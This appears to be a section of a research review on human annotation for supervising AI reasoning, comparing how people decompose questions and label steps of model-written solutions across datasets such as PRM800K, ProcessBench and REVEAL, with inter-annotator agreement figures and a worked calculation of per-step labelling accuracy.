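People differed more when they looked for evidence. Three workers searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step, all using the same decomposition. Geva and colleagues measured the overlap between two workers' sets of paragraphs, P₁ and P₂, with the Jaccard coefficient:

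J(P₁, P₂) = |P₁ ∩ P₂| / |P₁ ∪ P₂|

The overlap between two workers' choices is the number of paragraphs both chose, divided by the number at least one chose. If each picks two paragraphs and one is the same, the overlap is 1/3. The average was 0.43 for paragraphs and 0.69 for whole pages, so workers often found the same page but chose different parts of it.

Most of this variation looks harmless. Other workers judged the paragraphs that one searcher had found for each of 217 steps, and a majority considered them adequate for 93% of the steps. Combining the three workers' paragraphs also raised the share of questions that could be answered to 88%, from about 80% with one worker's paragraphs.

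### How people choose subgoals

Psychologists have studied how people divide up a task when nobody suggests how. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022), 806 participants each learned one of 30 networks of eight connected places by travelling around it on a screen. The researchers arranged the places randomly in a circle and hid most of the connections during each journey, so that participants couldn't pick a stopping point by its position on the screen. They then asked participants about ten journeys.

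People who worked out the network for themselves still tended to choose similar subgoals, but the wording of the question affected how similar they were. When participants were asked which location they would set as a subgoal, the average correlation between one participant's choices and the overall choices for that network was 0.71. The correlation was 0.63 when they were asked which location they would visit along the way, and 0.37 when they were asked to choose one place for instant teleportation. The last figure is noisier because participants answered that question only once.

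Correa and colleagues' explanation is that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the route much longer. Someone going from work to the post office might first head for a familiar café, because the way from there is easier to work out. Formally, the value of heading from place s to subgoal z is

R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) [R(π) − t]

Here π is a route that the planner might find, t is the time spent finding it, and P is the probability of that outcome. R(π) is minus the number of places on the route. Long routes and long planning both lower the value. To evaluate a set of subgoals, the researchers add up these values along the best sequence of subgoals for each journey, then average over all the journeys someone might make.

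The best subgoals depend on how the planner searches. In one of the paper's examples, splitting a journey at its midpoint saves effort for a planner who explores systematically, but adds effort for one who wanders at random and might have reached the goal without passing the midpoint. Among the theories that derive subgoals from their purpose, the one that best predicted people's choices assumed a systematic search that looks one step ahead, then two, and so on. A simple rule of choosing the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes predicted them even better. People may therefore agree when a task has an obvious point that most routes pass through, as the dates seem to be in the Aristotle question, and agree less when it has none.

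Even if this theory is right, it explains only which subgoals help the person making the plan. A supervisor checks a plan instead of searching for one, so the subgoals that make a route easy to find may not make errors easy to spot. The subgoals people named were also only weakly related to the routes they took. When several routes were equally short, the one a participant had taken was consistent with the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The two measurements were minutes apart, which probably weakened the link.

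### What a single gold decomposition gets wrong

In EntailmentBank, people accepted 58% of a model's proofs, but about 36% were scored correct by comparison with the stored proofs. This gap comes largely from differences in tree structure. Dalvi and colleagues gave the model exactly the facts that the stored proofs use, so it didn't lose marks by finding other facts.

Suppose the stored proof combines facts A, B and C in a single step. A model that combines A and B, then adds C, has also proved the conclusion. It scores 100% for its choice of facts but 0% for its steps, because neither step has the same inputs as the stored one. For example, the model's proof that a chocolate bar melting in the sun would change shape was valid and used all the right facts, but none of its steps counted as correct. The size of the gap is uncertain because people rated only 50 proofs. The true acceptance rate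 could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%, though even the low end is above 36%.

When a model can choose its own facts, the stored version becomes an even narrower standard. Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, give the example of explaining why clearing trees leads to soil erosion. The stored explanation is that roots inhibit erosion and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model produced the explanation that tree roots reduce erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. This explanation was good, but automatic scoring gave the model no credit because the two explanations had no facts in common.

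To find out how common this is, Jansen and colleagues had science teachers rate a shortlist of about 29 facts for each of 4,400 questions. The teachers accepted nearly all the facts in the stored explanations but found about 18 more relevant facts per question, roughly four times as many as the explanations contained. They rated about ten of the 18 as important or central, and 14% of the stored facts as extra detail that an explanation could do without.

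The choice of standard changed which model looked best. Jansen and colleagues tested three models that rank facts by relevance, using a score that rises as relevant facts move up the list. TFR-BERT came last when measured against the stored explanations, with 0.49 to RoBERTa's 0.57, but first when measured against the facts that the teachers rated important or central, with 0.63 to RoBERTa's 0.61. The second comparison favours TFR-BERT, which was trained on the teachers' ratings. Still, the results show that models can rank differently against a single stored explanation than against a broader human standard.

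Even with the teachers' ratings, automatic scoring underestimated the completeness of whole model-produced explanations by up to 36% compared with direct human judgement. The teachers also disagreed with each other, with raw agreement of 61% and a kappa of 0.46. Most of these disagreements were by one point on a four-point scale, and the teachers attributed them to personal preferences for fuller or minimal explanations. If one person writes the gold decomposition for a question, that person's preference becomes the standard for it.

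Storing several people's versions is a partial remedy. *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) collects three crowdworkers' explanations of the answer to each of 4,588 questions. The explanations consist of short statements linking two things, such as "Malfunkshun is a rock band". Inoue and colleagues then scored qualified workers' explanations as if a model had written them, comparing each with the stored version it matched best.

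| Stored versions | Overall score | Score for the things linked | Score for the wording of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 73.4 | 55.5 |
| 2 | 73.2 | 77.6 | 65.3 |
| 3 | 75.6 | 81.4 | 70.0 |

A competent person scores only 69 out of 100 against another competent person, so a model with the same score might be just as good. Much of the shortfall comes from differences in wording, as when one worker writes "is in" and another writes "is located in". This variation seems to do little harm. For 95.2% of the explanations, a majority of the other workers who judged them said they could answer the question from the explanation alone.

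### When a missing question changes the verdict

These results mostly support the view that disagreement between decompositions is harmless variation. But they all involve questions with a settled answer, which any sound decomposition will reach. Political claims are a harder test, because a claim can be accurate in every detail and still mislead.

In Chen and colleagues' ClaimDecomp dataset, two of eight annotators separately split each of 1,200 claims into yes/no questions. The annotators were freelancers with experience in literature or politics. For each claim, they read the paragraph in which professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact had justified their verdict, and wrote the questions that it answered. Three of the researchers then compared the two lists for 50 claims, looking for questions in one list whose meaning the other did not cover.

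The three researchers found no counterpart in the paired list for 18.4% of the questions. An average list has 2.7 questions, so this is about one unmatched question for every two lists, which Chen and colleagues regard as high agreement. The share was 26.1% in the longer list of each pair and 8.5% in the shorter one, which suggests that the lists usually differed because one annotator had left something out, not because the two had understood the claim differently. The 18.4% figure is approximate, because the researchers agreed only moderately on which questions lacked a counterpart (kappa 0.52).

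Omitting a question can change the result. Chen and colleagues tried a simple rule that converts the share of questions answered "yes" into one of PolitiFact's six ratings. Suppose two annotators both ask two questions answered "yes", and one adds a third answered "no". The shorter list gives a rating of "true" and the longer one "mostly true". With two extra questions answered "no", the rating falls to "half true".

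The rule was very sensitive to the choice of questions. When one of the researchers removed those that seemed irrelevant, an average of 0.3 per claim, the accuracy score for matching PolitiFact's rating rose from 0.29 to 0.45. A better rule would give important questions more weight, but it still couldn't account for questions nobody had asked.

The most important questions about a claim may be the easiest to leave out. Some questions follow from the claim's wording, while others require outside knowledge. For the claim that no other country has as many gun deaths as the United States, an annotator asked whether the United States also has the highest percentage of gun deaths. A checker who looked only at the total would miss this. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to write the questions from the claim alone, it recovered 74% of those that followed from the wording but only 18% of those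 that needed outside knowledge. Given the fact-checkers' paragraph as well, it recovered 95% and 50%. If people depend on the paragraph in a similar way, two annotators working without it would probably leave out more questions, and each would leave out different ones.

For oversight, differences in wording, order and tree structure are mostly harmless, and differences in strategy often are too. Omissions are more likely to cause harm, and they are hard to notice because every question in the shorter decomposition may be sensible and every answer correct.

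### How little double annotation exists

Few datasets allow anyone to compare two people's decompositions. Jansen and colleagues found only two datasets of multi-step explanations, R4C and eQASC, that store more than one explanation per question. For eQASC, a program generated ten candidate explanations per question and crowdworkers rated them, so the dataset shows which explanations people accept but not which they would write. The high "annotation consistency" that Wolfson and colleagues report for BREAK means that software could translate the steps reliably, and it doesn't compare annotators with each other.

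| Dataset | Items with several human versions | What all the writers saw |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 50 questions, two versions each | the answer and the question writer's facts |
| R4C | 4,588 questions, three versions each | articles containing the answer, with key sentences highlighted |
| ClaimDecomp | 1,200 claims, two versions each | the fact-checkers' justification |

In all three cases the writers worked independently but from the same material, which contained or implied the answer. None of these datasets shows how two people would divide up a question that neither could answer.

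Comparing decompositions is harder than paying for more of them. MoNaCo has one decomposition per question, and at the rate Wolfson and colleagues paid, a second one for every question would have cost only about $660. But the automatic measures for comparing the pairs are unreliable, and even Chen and colleagues, reading short lists of questions by hand, often disagreed about which ones matched.

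## How people label the steps of a model's reasoning

Whoever runs a step-labelling project first has to decide where each step ends, what counts as an error, whether labelling continues after the first error, and what the annotator sees besides the solution. These decisions matter even though labelling may look easier than writing a decomposition, since the annotator only judges steps the model has already written. Two annotators who agree completely about what is wrong with a solution can still label its steps differently if they follow different rules.

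Uesato and colleagues' dataset and PRM800K differ on these questions, and two later datasets differ from both. For *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, mostly at competition level, and had experts mark the first error in each. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset of answers to general-knowledge questions, including some from StrategyQA and MuSiQue. Its main part has 3,360 labelled steps.

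### Where one step ends

The simplest way to divide a solution is at its line breaks, as Uesato and colleagues did. This can produce empty steps. In one solution to a problem about catching sea creatures, an annotator marked a blank line before the final answer as the first mistake, although the researchers thought the solution was correct.

Lightman and colleagues avoided some of this by training the model to write one step per line. They collected solutions in that format, kept those with correct final answers, and briefly trained the model on them, which was intended to teach only the format.

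The twelve models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions had no such training. Some put in so many line breaks that a step was often a fragment, while others wrote long paragraphs that combined several inferences. Zheng and colleagues therefore deleted all the line breaks and had another language model insert new ones without changing the text. The model changed the text anyway in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer had changed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *LSR-Ben* for solutions in science and logic. They checked 360 samples by hand and found the steps had become more even.

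In REVEAL, a program treats each sentence as a step. This works because the models wrote short sentences that stand alone. Jacovi and colleagues note that a sentence combining several claims would need to be split further before anyone could label it.

The divisions between steps determine how much text each label covers. In the face-mask problem, the model correctly calculated that Tyrion uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, then wrote a garbled sentence about two days. If these are separate steps, one is correct and the other is incorrect, but if they are combined in a single paragraph, the whole paragraph counts as one incorrect step. The share of correct steps in a dataset therefore depends partly on how the text was formatted, which a language model decided in ProcessBench and LSR-Ben.

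### What counts as an error

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", defined as a step that expresses incorrect information or that the model would have to undo before it could reach the correct solution. The word "major" leaves room for judgement. In one of their examples, an annotator marked a step as a major mistake even though it correctly gives $6 as the price of 60 cookies at $0.10 each. The annotator may have objected because the calculation used 0.1000000000000002 instead of 0.10, a difference far too small to affect the answer.

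Zheng and colleagues gave their experts four types of error to look for:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, where the model misunderstands an idea or the problem itself
- completeness errors, where a missing condition or justification affects whether the solution is valid

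The list was not exhaustive, and the experts could also rely on their own judgement. They did not have to name the type of error they found, because Zheng and colleagues thought sorting errors by type was impractical. Sun and colleagues did require this, using a different list that separates false outside knowledge from statements that contradict the problem, such as placing John in London when the problem puts him in New York. A supervisor can settle the first kind of error by consulting a reference work and the second by rereading the question.

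Completeness errors are hard to locate because they are omissions. Suppose a model rewrites x² + x = 0 as x(x + 1) = 0, deduces that x + 1 must be 0 if x is not 0, and answers x = −1. Every step before the answer is true, but the solution x = 0 is missing. Labelers following the PRM800K instructions would mark the final answer as the error, but an expert working on ProcessBench could reasonably have marked the previous step, where the model covered only the case in which x is not 0.

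PRM800K has three labels: positive, negative and neutral. Lightman and colleagues describe them differently in the main text of their paper than in its appendix.

| Label | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | correct and reasonable | meets the conditions for neutral and also makes progress |
| Neutral | ambiguous, for example subtly misleading, or valid but a poor suggestion | appropriate, reasonable and correct, with only easily verified computations |
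| Negative | incorrect or unreasonable | everything else |

A step that accurately restates the problem would be positive under the first description and neutral under the second. A subtly misleading step would be neutral under the first and probably negative under the second. The published data include a step that just restates the problem and is labeled neutral, which fits the second description, the one in the appendix.

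Lightman and colleagues say that neutral labels can count as either positive or negative when the trained model scores solutions. Zheng and colleagues counted them as positive when they trained a checker on PRM800K. That makes sense if neutral steps are correct but unhelpful, but if some are misleading, the checker learns to accept misleading steps.

According to the appendix, a correct step is also negative if people can't easily verify its computations. The labellers' instructions set the limit for verifying a step at about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer for someone rusty in the subject, and a step that required pen and paper was "bad". This suits oversight in one respect, since it rewards reasoning that people can follow, but it also means that a step with a negative label in PRM800K isn't always false.

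*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for proofs and other answers to recent olympiad problems. A step counts as correct only if the model has also justified the results it uses and applied them properly, so a true statement can be marked wrong because the model hasn't shown why it is true.

### After the first error

Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates x = 2 when x is 3. The next steps may apply flawless algebra to the wrong number. An annotator could call those steps correct, because each follows from the one before, or incorrect, because they lead to a wrong result. Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by recording only where the first error occurs.

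Uesato and colleagues also asked annotators only for the first major mistake, but they derived a label for every step from it, counting the mistake and everything after it as incorrect. Their training set has 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, so it contains only about one human judgement for every six labels.

Lightman and colleagues first tried having labellers continue solutions past errors. Labellers judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. The solution then continued from a positive step, or a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress, while others needed constant correction. This phase supplied only about 5% of the labels. In the second phase, labellers received complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

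Stopping there also simplified the comparison with outcome supervision. Labeling later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage and cost more per solution.

The annotation program documented in *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* uses the first-error convention by default. The annotator clicks on the first incorrect step, and the program marks all the earlier ones correct. This is quick, but a "correct" label then means only that the annotator didn't object to the step, and they may not have read it carefully.

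The convention works less well for models that correct their own mistakes. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, point out that in long reasoning a model often makes an error and then recovers, so correct steps can follow incorrect ones. Under their rules, a later step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier error (error propagation) and correct if it fixes the error or starts a new approach without errors (error cessation). A language model applied these rules to most of their data. They also found that existing automatic checkers were worse at accepting solutions in which the model had corrected itself than solutions with no errors.

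In Hard2Verify, annotators label every step, and they mark a step incorrect if it derives from an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues took this rule from mathematics competitions, where a solution must be right throughout to earn full marks. The annotators labelled 780 of the 1,860 steps incorrect, but the models may have made fewer separate mistakes, since one early error can make many later steps incorrect.

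*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses nearly the opposite rule. An AI model labels each step independently, and people check a sample. A step is an error if it repeats an earlier false claim, but not if its own claims are true, even if it follows a false one.

In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a paper on logic puzzles, human annotators preserve more information by splitting each step into a premise and a conclusion. A step with a flawed premise is a "compounded failure" if its conclusion is also wrong, and "fortuitous correctness" if its conclusion happens to be right. The annotators also record whether an error was carried over from earlier. This scheme removes most of the ambiguity in Zheng and colleagues' example, but it requires several judgements per step.

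### What the labeller sees

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, the model's solution and a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the correct final answer, which they thought would help those who had misunderstood a problem. They didn't provide a reference solution because they didn't want to bias labellers towards one way of solving the problem.

The selection of solutions may also have biased PRM800K's labellers towards finding mistakes. To get the most from each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current checker. In the second phase, only 13% ended in a correct solution. Labellers who had worked on the project for a while would have expected a mistake, and may have been quicker to see one in an unclear step.

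Zheng and colleagues first asked experts to find errors in existing solutions without giving them reference solutions. The experts had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had passed an examination, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, which made the labelling slower and less accurate. Zheng and colleagues then added reference solutions and answers, but still told the experts to check every step. Pandit and colleagues also gave the official solutions to their annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics.

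This result suggests that judging steps may not be much easier than solving the problem. The experts could read each step, but they were often unsure whether it was correct without knowing how a correct solution would proceed. A reference solution removes that difficulty, but a supervisor of new work won't have one. A reference solution may also make an unusual but valid step look wrong, as Lightman and colleagues worried.

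### Separating facts from logic

A single label of "incorrect" doesn't show whether the model stated a false fact or drew a bad inference. Jacovi and colleagues therefore divide the judgement into four questions:

1. Is the step relevant to the question? An irrelevant step doesn't make the reasoning wrong.
2. Does the step introduce new information, draw an inference from the question or earlier steps, or do both?
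3. If it introduces information, does a given source support it fully, support it partially, contradict it, or do none of these?
4. If it draws an inference, does the inference follow?

Annotators answer the third question in a separate task, because Jacovi and colleagues found that checking facts and checking logic interfere with each other. In the logic task, annotators assume that every outside fact is true. For example, if a model's answer gives populations of 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, the inference that Texas has more people is correct, even though the figure for Texas is far too high.

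In the other task, annotators compare each factual step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and stop when one fully supports or contradicts it. Of the factual steps in REVEAL's main part, 38.6% were unsupported, but Jacovi and colleagues investigated 40 of these and found that 21 were true. The "unsupported" label fairly describes how a step relates to its evidence, but it is a poor guide to whether the step is false because it depends on what the search program found.

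Once an inference is incorrect, the logical correctness of later inferences is undefined, but annotators can still check later facts. REVEAL therefore keeps some information that the first-error convention discards. The method is slow. Each step took five to ten minutes to annotate, and five people annotated each one.

### Choosing and checking the labellers

Uesato and colleagues tested candidate annotators on four solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three right, and 21 of 91 passed. The test was so short that someone who finds the right step 60% of the time would pass it 48% of the time. During the project, two annotators labelled every solution for a fifth of the training problems. The researchers then removed all the work of four people whose agreement with others was below 75%, which made up 21% of the training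 data.

To qualify for the second phase of PRM800K, candidates labelled 30 test questions and had to agree at least 75% of the time with the researchers, who had marked the steps that could reasonably count as incorrect. If each question is a single right-or-wrong trial, someone with a 60% chance of getting each one right would pass about 4% of the time. Lightman and colleagues also mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each of ten rounds of labelling. They removed people whose work had become too poor and used the common mistakes to write training material for the rest.

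These tests keep out careless labellers, but they also select people who see errors the way the researchers do, which is part of why the remaining labellers agree. The entry test that Uesato and colleagues used contained only solutions on which the researchers had all agreed, so it showed little about how candidates would handle borderline steps.

Projects also differ in how they handle disagreements between annotators. For ProcessBench, three experts labelled each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed, and acknowledge that these may include especially difficult problems. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15%, but they required only two of three annotators to agree, and those who disagreed first read one another's reasons and had two chances to change their labels. Some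 may have done so because they were outnumbered rather than because they heard a good argument.

Jacovi and colleagues published the disputed cases as a separate set. If fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label for any step, the whole answer went into this set, which holds 18% of the answers. Researchers can study these answers to see where human judgement is unreliable, which they can't do with the solutions dropped from ProcessBench and LSR-Ben.

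### One solution under seven sets of rules

The model's answer to the face-mask problem illustrates how the sets of rules differ. The first step is correct. The second is garbled and includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day", but the model still reaches the right answer. The table shows the labels each set of rules would most naturally produce.

| Rules | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Final answer: 12 |
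|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| PRM800K | positive | negative | no label |
| ProcessBench | before the first error | first error | no label |
| REVEAL | correct inference | false fact, incorrect inference | undefined |
| Hard2Verify | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* | no error | error | no error |
| *PHANTOM RECALL* | logically sound | fortuitous correctness | fortuitous correctness |

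Some of these labels are debatable. A lenient annotator might treat the second step as clumsily worded, since the multiplication is right. Under REVEAL's rules, that annotator would assume the odd claim about days to be true and might accept the inference. The final answer would then be labeled a correct inference instead of undefined. In ProcessBench, the same annotator might report no error.

Even without such disagreements, the share of labelled steps that count as correct is one in three under Uesato and colleagues' rules, one in two in PRM800K, and two in three if each step is judged on its own. A checker trained on these labels would learn to reject the line "Final answer: 12" under Uesato and colleagues' rules and to accept it if each step is judged on its own, but would learn nothing about it from PRM800K. Researchers who combine datasets can remove this conflict by keeping only the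 labels up to the first error. They would still have to deal with different step sizes, and with PRM800K's negative labels for steps that are correct but hard to check.

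## How far step labellers agree and why they part

Annotators who follow the same rules still label some steps differently, and how often they disagree depends heavily on the kind of solution. In the word-problem experiments by Uesato and colleagues, agreement (kappa) was 0.915 for one group of solutions and 0.34 for another.

### Mathematics

The higher figure comes from training data, where two raters each looked for the first error in the same solutions and gave the same answer 92% of the time. They could choose any step or none, so they would have agreed by chance only about 6% of the time, which is why kappa is so close to raw agreement. The figure is probably slightly too high, because Uesato and colleagues had already used these solutions to find and remove the four raters who agreed least with the others.

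The lower figure comes from solutions with correct final answers, which raters checked for any error. Raw agreement was still 87%. But if both raters found errors equally often, these numbers imply that each found one in about 11% of the solutions, and that both did in only about a quarter of the solutions where at least one did. Uesato and colleagues think the figure is lower because a wrong final answer often comes from a clear-cut mistake, while an error that leaves the answer intact can be more subtle.

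Because of this disagreement, the ratings support only rough comparisons between training methods. The best model's average error rate was 3.4%, but it was 6.8% if one rater's objection was enough and 0.0% if both had to object. Raters objected to about 14 of its 200 solutions, and never both to the same one. The six best methods had average error rates between 3.4% and 5.5%, a gap of 2.1 points, but each method's rate varied by about 6 to 8 points depending on whether one or both raters had to object, so the ratings can't be used to pick the best of the six. They can still be used to separate good methods from bad ones, since the worst model's rate was 7.9% even when both raters had to object.

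For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues report how often the first three experts agreed on which step was the first error, or agreed that there was none.

| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

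The columns differ partly because of the task. Three experts agree on a faulty Omni-MATH solution only if they all choose the same step out of eight or nine, whereas on a sound solution they only need to find no error. Solutions to harder problems are also longer, which gives the experts more steps to choose from. But agreement also falls on error-free solutions as problems get harder, and length should matter less there, so difficulty itself probably makes experts less consistent.

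These percentages exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, or only about 46% of all the solutions they labelled, even though they had reference solutions.

Harder problems also produce more solutions that reach the correct answer despite an error in the steps, the kind that divided the raters in the word-problem experiments. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the ProcessBench experts found an error in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. A supervisor needs step labels most for these flawed solutions, but the labels may also be least reliable for them.

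### Facts, science, medicine and code

Agreement was lower for REVEAL's answers to general-knowledge questions. Jacovi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for whether a source supports a step's facts and 0.46 for whether its logic is valid. Raw agreement on logic could still be high, because 87.5% of the logical steps were correct. If every annotator marked that share of steps correct, an alpha of 0.46 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 88% of steps. Of the steps that at least one of them marked incorrect, both would have marked only about a third incorrect.

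Jacovi and colleagues set aside any answer that contained a disputed step. This excluded 224 answers, 18% of the total, although only about 250 steps, or 6% of all steps, were disputed.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, found much higher agreement on a similar task. Models answered questions from supplied passages, and pairs of annotators judged whether the passages supported each step. Kappa was 0.82 for that judgement and 0.75 for the type of error. This is impressive because the researchers had chosen 437 answers on which three AI judges disagreed.

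However, they removed some doubtful cases in advance. They filtered out more than half the questions from two collections of logic problems because the passage alone didn't settle the answer, and annotators could skip answers that didn't suit the task. The rules were also strict about outside knowledge. One model wrote that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is true but not in the passages, so the step counts as an error. A REVEAL annotator might have accepted a similar statement as common knowledge.

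In LSR-Ben, the dataset of science and logic solutions, all three annotators agreed on 72% to 92% of the solutions, depending on the subject. Sun and colleagues report 76.4% overall, although their nine subject figures average about 81%. Agreement was measured after annotators had read one another's reasons and could change their labels. The ProcessBench figures for competition mathematics are based on the first three experts' labels without that step, so the 87% for physics in LSR-Ben doesn't show that physics solutions are easier to label.

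In medicine, *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to insert errors into sound reasoning, such as an invented test result or a missing safety check, and to propose labels for the steps. Two physicians separately reviewed the same 1,000 altered pieces of reasoning and agreed on 84.7% of the 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69.

Both physicians saw the same proposed labels, and accepting them as accurate counted as choosing every one, so two physicians who accepted a set without much thought would agree on all of its steps. The inserted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones. Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained a simple program to score how suspicious a step was, using only that step's words. Given a wrong step and a right one of similar length and position, it gave the wrong one the higher score about 75% of the time.

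The highest agreement figures come from coding. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge a model's reasoning about what a piece of code does or whether it has a bug. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.91 for the first task and 0.95 for the second. The experts disagreed on only 6 of 139 items in the first task and 9 of 252 in the second. But they judged each piece of reasoning as a whole, so these figures don't show whether they would have objected to the same step. They had also written the guidelines together, which gave them a shared understanding that newly hired annotators would lack.

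### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The projects measured different things at different stages, so the differences between these numbers may not mean that reasoning about code is easier to judge than medical reasoning, or that medical reasoning is easier to judge than general knowledge.

| Data | What annotators judged | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, training | the first error | 92%, kappa 0.915 | after removing the least consistent raters |
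| Uesato and colleagues, evaluation | any error, when the answer is right | 87%, kappa 0.34 | few solutions with errors |
| ProcessBench | the first error | all three agree on 48% to 96% | discarded solutions left out |
| REVEAL | each step's facts and logic | alpha 0.49 and 0.46 | five annotators, up to four labels |
| GRACE | each step's support in a text | kappa 0.82 | annotators could skip answers |
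| LSR-Ben | the first error | all three agree on 72% to 92% | after exchanging reasons |
| MedPRMBench | each step, with labels proposed | 84.7%, kappa 0.69 | both physicians saw the same proposals |
| Li and colleagues | the reasoning as a whole | kappa 0.91 and 0.95 | annotators wrote the rules |

Even when studies use the same measure of agreement, the mix of right and wrong steps affects the result. The physicians had slightly lower raw agreement than the raters who judged word problems with correct answers (84.7% against 87%), but their kappa was twice as high. Their figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so they must have marked close to half the steps as wrong. Each word-problem rater objected to about one solution in nine, which puts chance agreement at about 80%. The two kappas would therefore differ a great deal even if both groups were equally careful.

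Comparisons within one project are more reliable than comparisons between projects. Zheng and colleagues used the same procedure for all four sources in ProcessBench, so the fall in agreement from grade-school to olympiad problems is good evidence that difficulty affects agreement. A similar comparison between subjects would require giving comparable annotators the same rules and measuring agreement before any discussion or filtering, which none of these projects did across mathematics, medicine and code.

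### What annotators disagree about

To find out why annotators disagreed, Jacovi and colleagues read the labels and written comments for every disputed step in REVEAL and assigned each step one or more likely causes. The table leaves out a few rare causes.

| Likely cause | 199 disputes about facts | 52 disputes about logic |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge or everyday inference | 26% | 15% |
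| Boundary between two labels | 24% | none |
| Specialised knowledge | 13% | 8% |
| Approximation stated too exactly | 13% | none |
| Unclear reference or standard | 13% | 31% |
| Averages and ranges | 10% | none |
| Different time frames | 10% | 2% |
| Calculation or units | none | 42% |
| Invalid inference in an earlier step | 1% | 29% |
| Relevance to the question | none | 23% |

Disputes about calculations and units involve arithmetic or conversions that are hard to verify. They may be unusually common in REVEAL because a quarter of its questions ask for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. In many of these disputes, one annotator has presumably made a mistake that could be identified with a calculator.

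When a step contains an unclear reference, annotators can disagree and both may be right. One model generated a step claiming that Jonathan Nolan directed *Westworld*. According to the evidence, he directed the first episode of the television series. *Westworld* could also refer to a film, and directing one episode is not the same as directing a series. Whether the step is true depends on its intended meaning, which annotators have to guess from the sentence alone, whereas a supervisor might be able to ask the model.

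Annotators are supposed to judge only the inference in the current step, but Jacovi and colleagues suspect that some found this hard after a previous step had gone wrong. Annotators may also disagree about relevance, or whether a step contributes anything, when the step is hard to follow or only loosely connected to the question.

When annotators disagreed about facts, it was most often over how much they could take for granted. Some accepted without stated evidence that a civil war takes place within one country, or that an animal with prey is a predator, while others wanted the evidence to include this. Many other disputes were about whether to label a statement "partially supported" or "unsupported", despite an attempt in the instructions to explain the difference. Annotators also disagreed about how exact a statement must be. For example, a model might write that there are around 7.5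 billion people when the figure in the source is 7.55 billion, or call Maradona a soccer player when he is described in the source as a former one.

Jacovi and colleagues think that clearer instructions would reduce disagreement over background knowledge and the boundaries between labels, and that annotators who know the subject would help with some of the rest. *GRACE* had a rule against outside knowledge and much higher agreement, which offers some support for clearer instructions, though the two projects also differ in other ways. But a rule that settles whether a retired player counts as a player makes the labels more consistent without making them more correct, and an automatic checker trained on those labels learns to treat the convention as part of good reasoning.

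### What 90% agreement means for ten steps

Someone who relies on a whole chain of reasoning needs all its labels to be right, so even a small error rate per step can matter. Raw agreement gives a rough idea of that rate. Suppose two annotators label each step correct or incorrect, each is right with probability a whichever label is the true one, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so raw agreement A is

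A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a, and assuming that annotators do better than guessing, gives

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 90% agreement, a is 0.947. The chance that one annotator labels ten steps all correctly is then 0.947¹⁰, or about 58%.

| Raw agreement | Accuracy of each annotator | All of 10 steps right | All of 30 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.7% | 30% | 3% |
| 84.7% | 91.7% | 42% | 7% |
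| 90% | 94.7% | 58% | 20% |
| 95% | 97.4% | 77% | 46% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 95% | 86% |

The second row uses the physicians' agreement in MedPRMBench, where a piece of altered reasoning has about ten steps. The calculation applies less directly to ProcessBench, where an expert makes one judgement about the location of the first error.

If annotators make mistakes independently, taking a majority vote helps a great deal. If three annotators are each right on 94.7% of steps, their majority vote is right on 99.2% of steps, and on every step of a ten-step solution 92% of the time.

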